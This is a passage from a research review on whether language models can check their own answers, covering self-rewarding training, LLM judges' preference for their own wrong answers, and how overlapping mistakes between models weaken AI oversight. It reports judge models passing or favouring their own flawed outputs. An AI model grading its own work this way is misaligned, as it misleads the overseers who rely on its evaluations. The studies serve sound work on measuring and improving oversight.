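On mathematics problems, when models wrote a justification and a mark out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, and the growth appeared linear in the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Stronger models removed a larger share of their errors but had fewer to remove.

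The pattern also depended on the task. The table shows the absolute gap in percentage points for the Qwen-2 models. In mathematics, the researchers kept only answers that passed three different checks.

| Model | Mathematics | Trivia | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.1 | about 0 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 5.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 3.7 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

On trivia questions, none of the models benefited from checking their answers, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues argue that a model either learned the fact or did not, so checking adds little. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited. Checking raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models could not reliably check a finished Sudoku, although doing so is easy in principle.

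The first row is also a partial exception to the finding that the smallest models cannot improve themselves. The 0.5B model gained almost nothing from written judgements, but it gained 3.4 points when the researchers instead used the probability it assigned to the word "Correct".

Song and colleagues also had models check one another's answers. The gap grew when the checker was stronger and shrank when the writer was stronger, because a stronger writer's mistakes were harder to spot. When a model grades itself, the checker and the writer are the same model, so their abilities change together. A strong model would therefore still benefit from a stronger checker, if one existed.

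More rounds of training did not extend the benefit. For Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. The researchers suggest that training removed rare correct answers because the models failed to recognise them as correct.

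Later work has changed parts of this picture. Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts showed that a gap for facts does exist during part of training. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that Qwen3-1.7B could learn Countdown from its own checks, although Song and colleagues' 7B models could not check Sudoku. The two puzzles differ, but parameter counts from 2024 are an unreliable guide to what newer models can check.

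### When a model prefers its own answer

Models acting as judges tend to prefer their own answers, possibly because those answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this explanation on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and saw each pair in both orders.

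The stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem and only one of the two solutions was right, its own was right 97% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they preferred their own answers more often than weaker models did. When only the other solution was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

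These figures are compatible. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another in 1,000 pairs, each with one correct answer, and its own is correct in 960. If it picks its own answer in 950 of those 960 pairs and in 34 of the other 40, about 97% of its picks for its own answer are correct, but it still picks its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

Chen and colleagues also found that models that give better answers are better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every pair included the judge's own answer. In the example, a judge that always chose its own answer would be right 96% of the time.

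A judge model that votes for its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring whether the judge voted for it less often. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained, so most of it came from the judge's difficulty with the question.

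The rest was larger in stronger models. The table shows results for MMLU.

| Judge | Average vote for own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
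| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |

The excess rises with size in both families, though the figures for the strongest models are based on only 50 to 60 mistakes each. In mathematics, the excess reached 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B but was slightly negative for both 70B Llama models.

For self-rewarding training, the 89.6% is the more worrying part. A policy's uniform preference for its own work cancels out, but its difficulty in recognising wrong answers remains and is greatest on the questions where it most needs correction. Reasoning before the verdict may help. Chen and colleagues found that it greatly reduced votes for wrong answers, especially in models trained to reason at length. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in the Qwen models.

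Precise criteria do not eliminate judges' bias toward their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer followed a formatting instruction. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if the answer was their own. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which may partly explain why the untrained Qwen3-32B gave itself so much higher a score there than GPT-4.1 gave it.

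*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias on another set of medical questions. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and seven still did so without a rubric. Hiding who wrote each answer did not help, since the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges knew. Developers should therefore not use the trained model, or a copy of it, to judge whether self-rewarding has worked.

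### Other models make similar mistakes

Another model can take over the judging, but it may have the same blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

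$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would give the same answer about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

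Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. With accuracy controlled, the effect was generally weaker for the larger judges.

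Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. If this trend has continued in newer models, a second model's verdict adds less independent information than it used to, and panels of judges are less useful. The study used multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, so it does not show how similar today's models are when they write essays or proofs.

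Overlapping mistakes also seem to make one model's labels less useful for training another. The researchers first trained small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on a task, then used their labels to train models of 7 to 9 billion. Averaged over 15 language tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. True labels would have raised it to 86.3%, so the small models' labels produced about two-thirds of the possible gain. The gain was larger where the two models initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.
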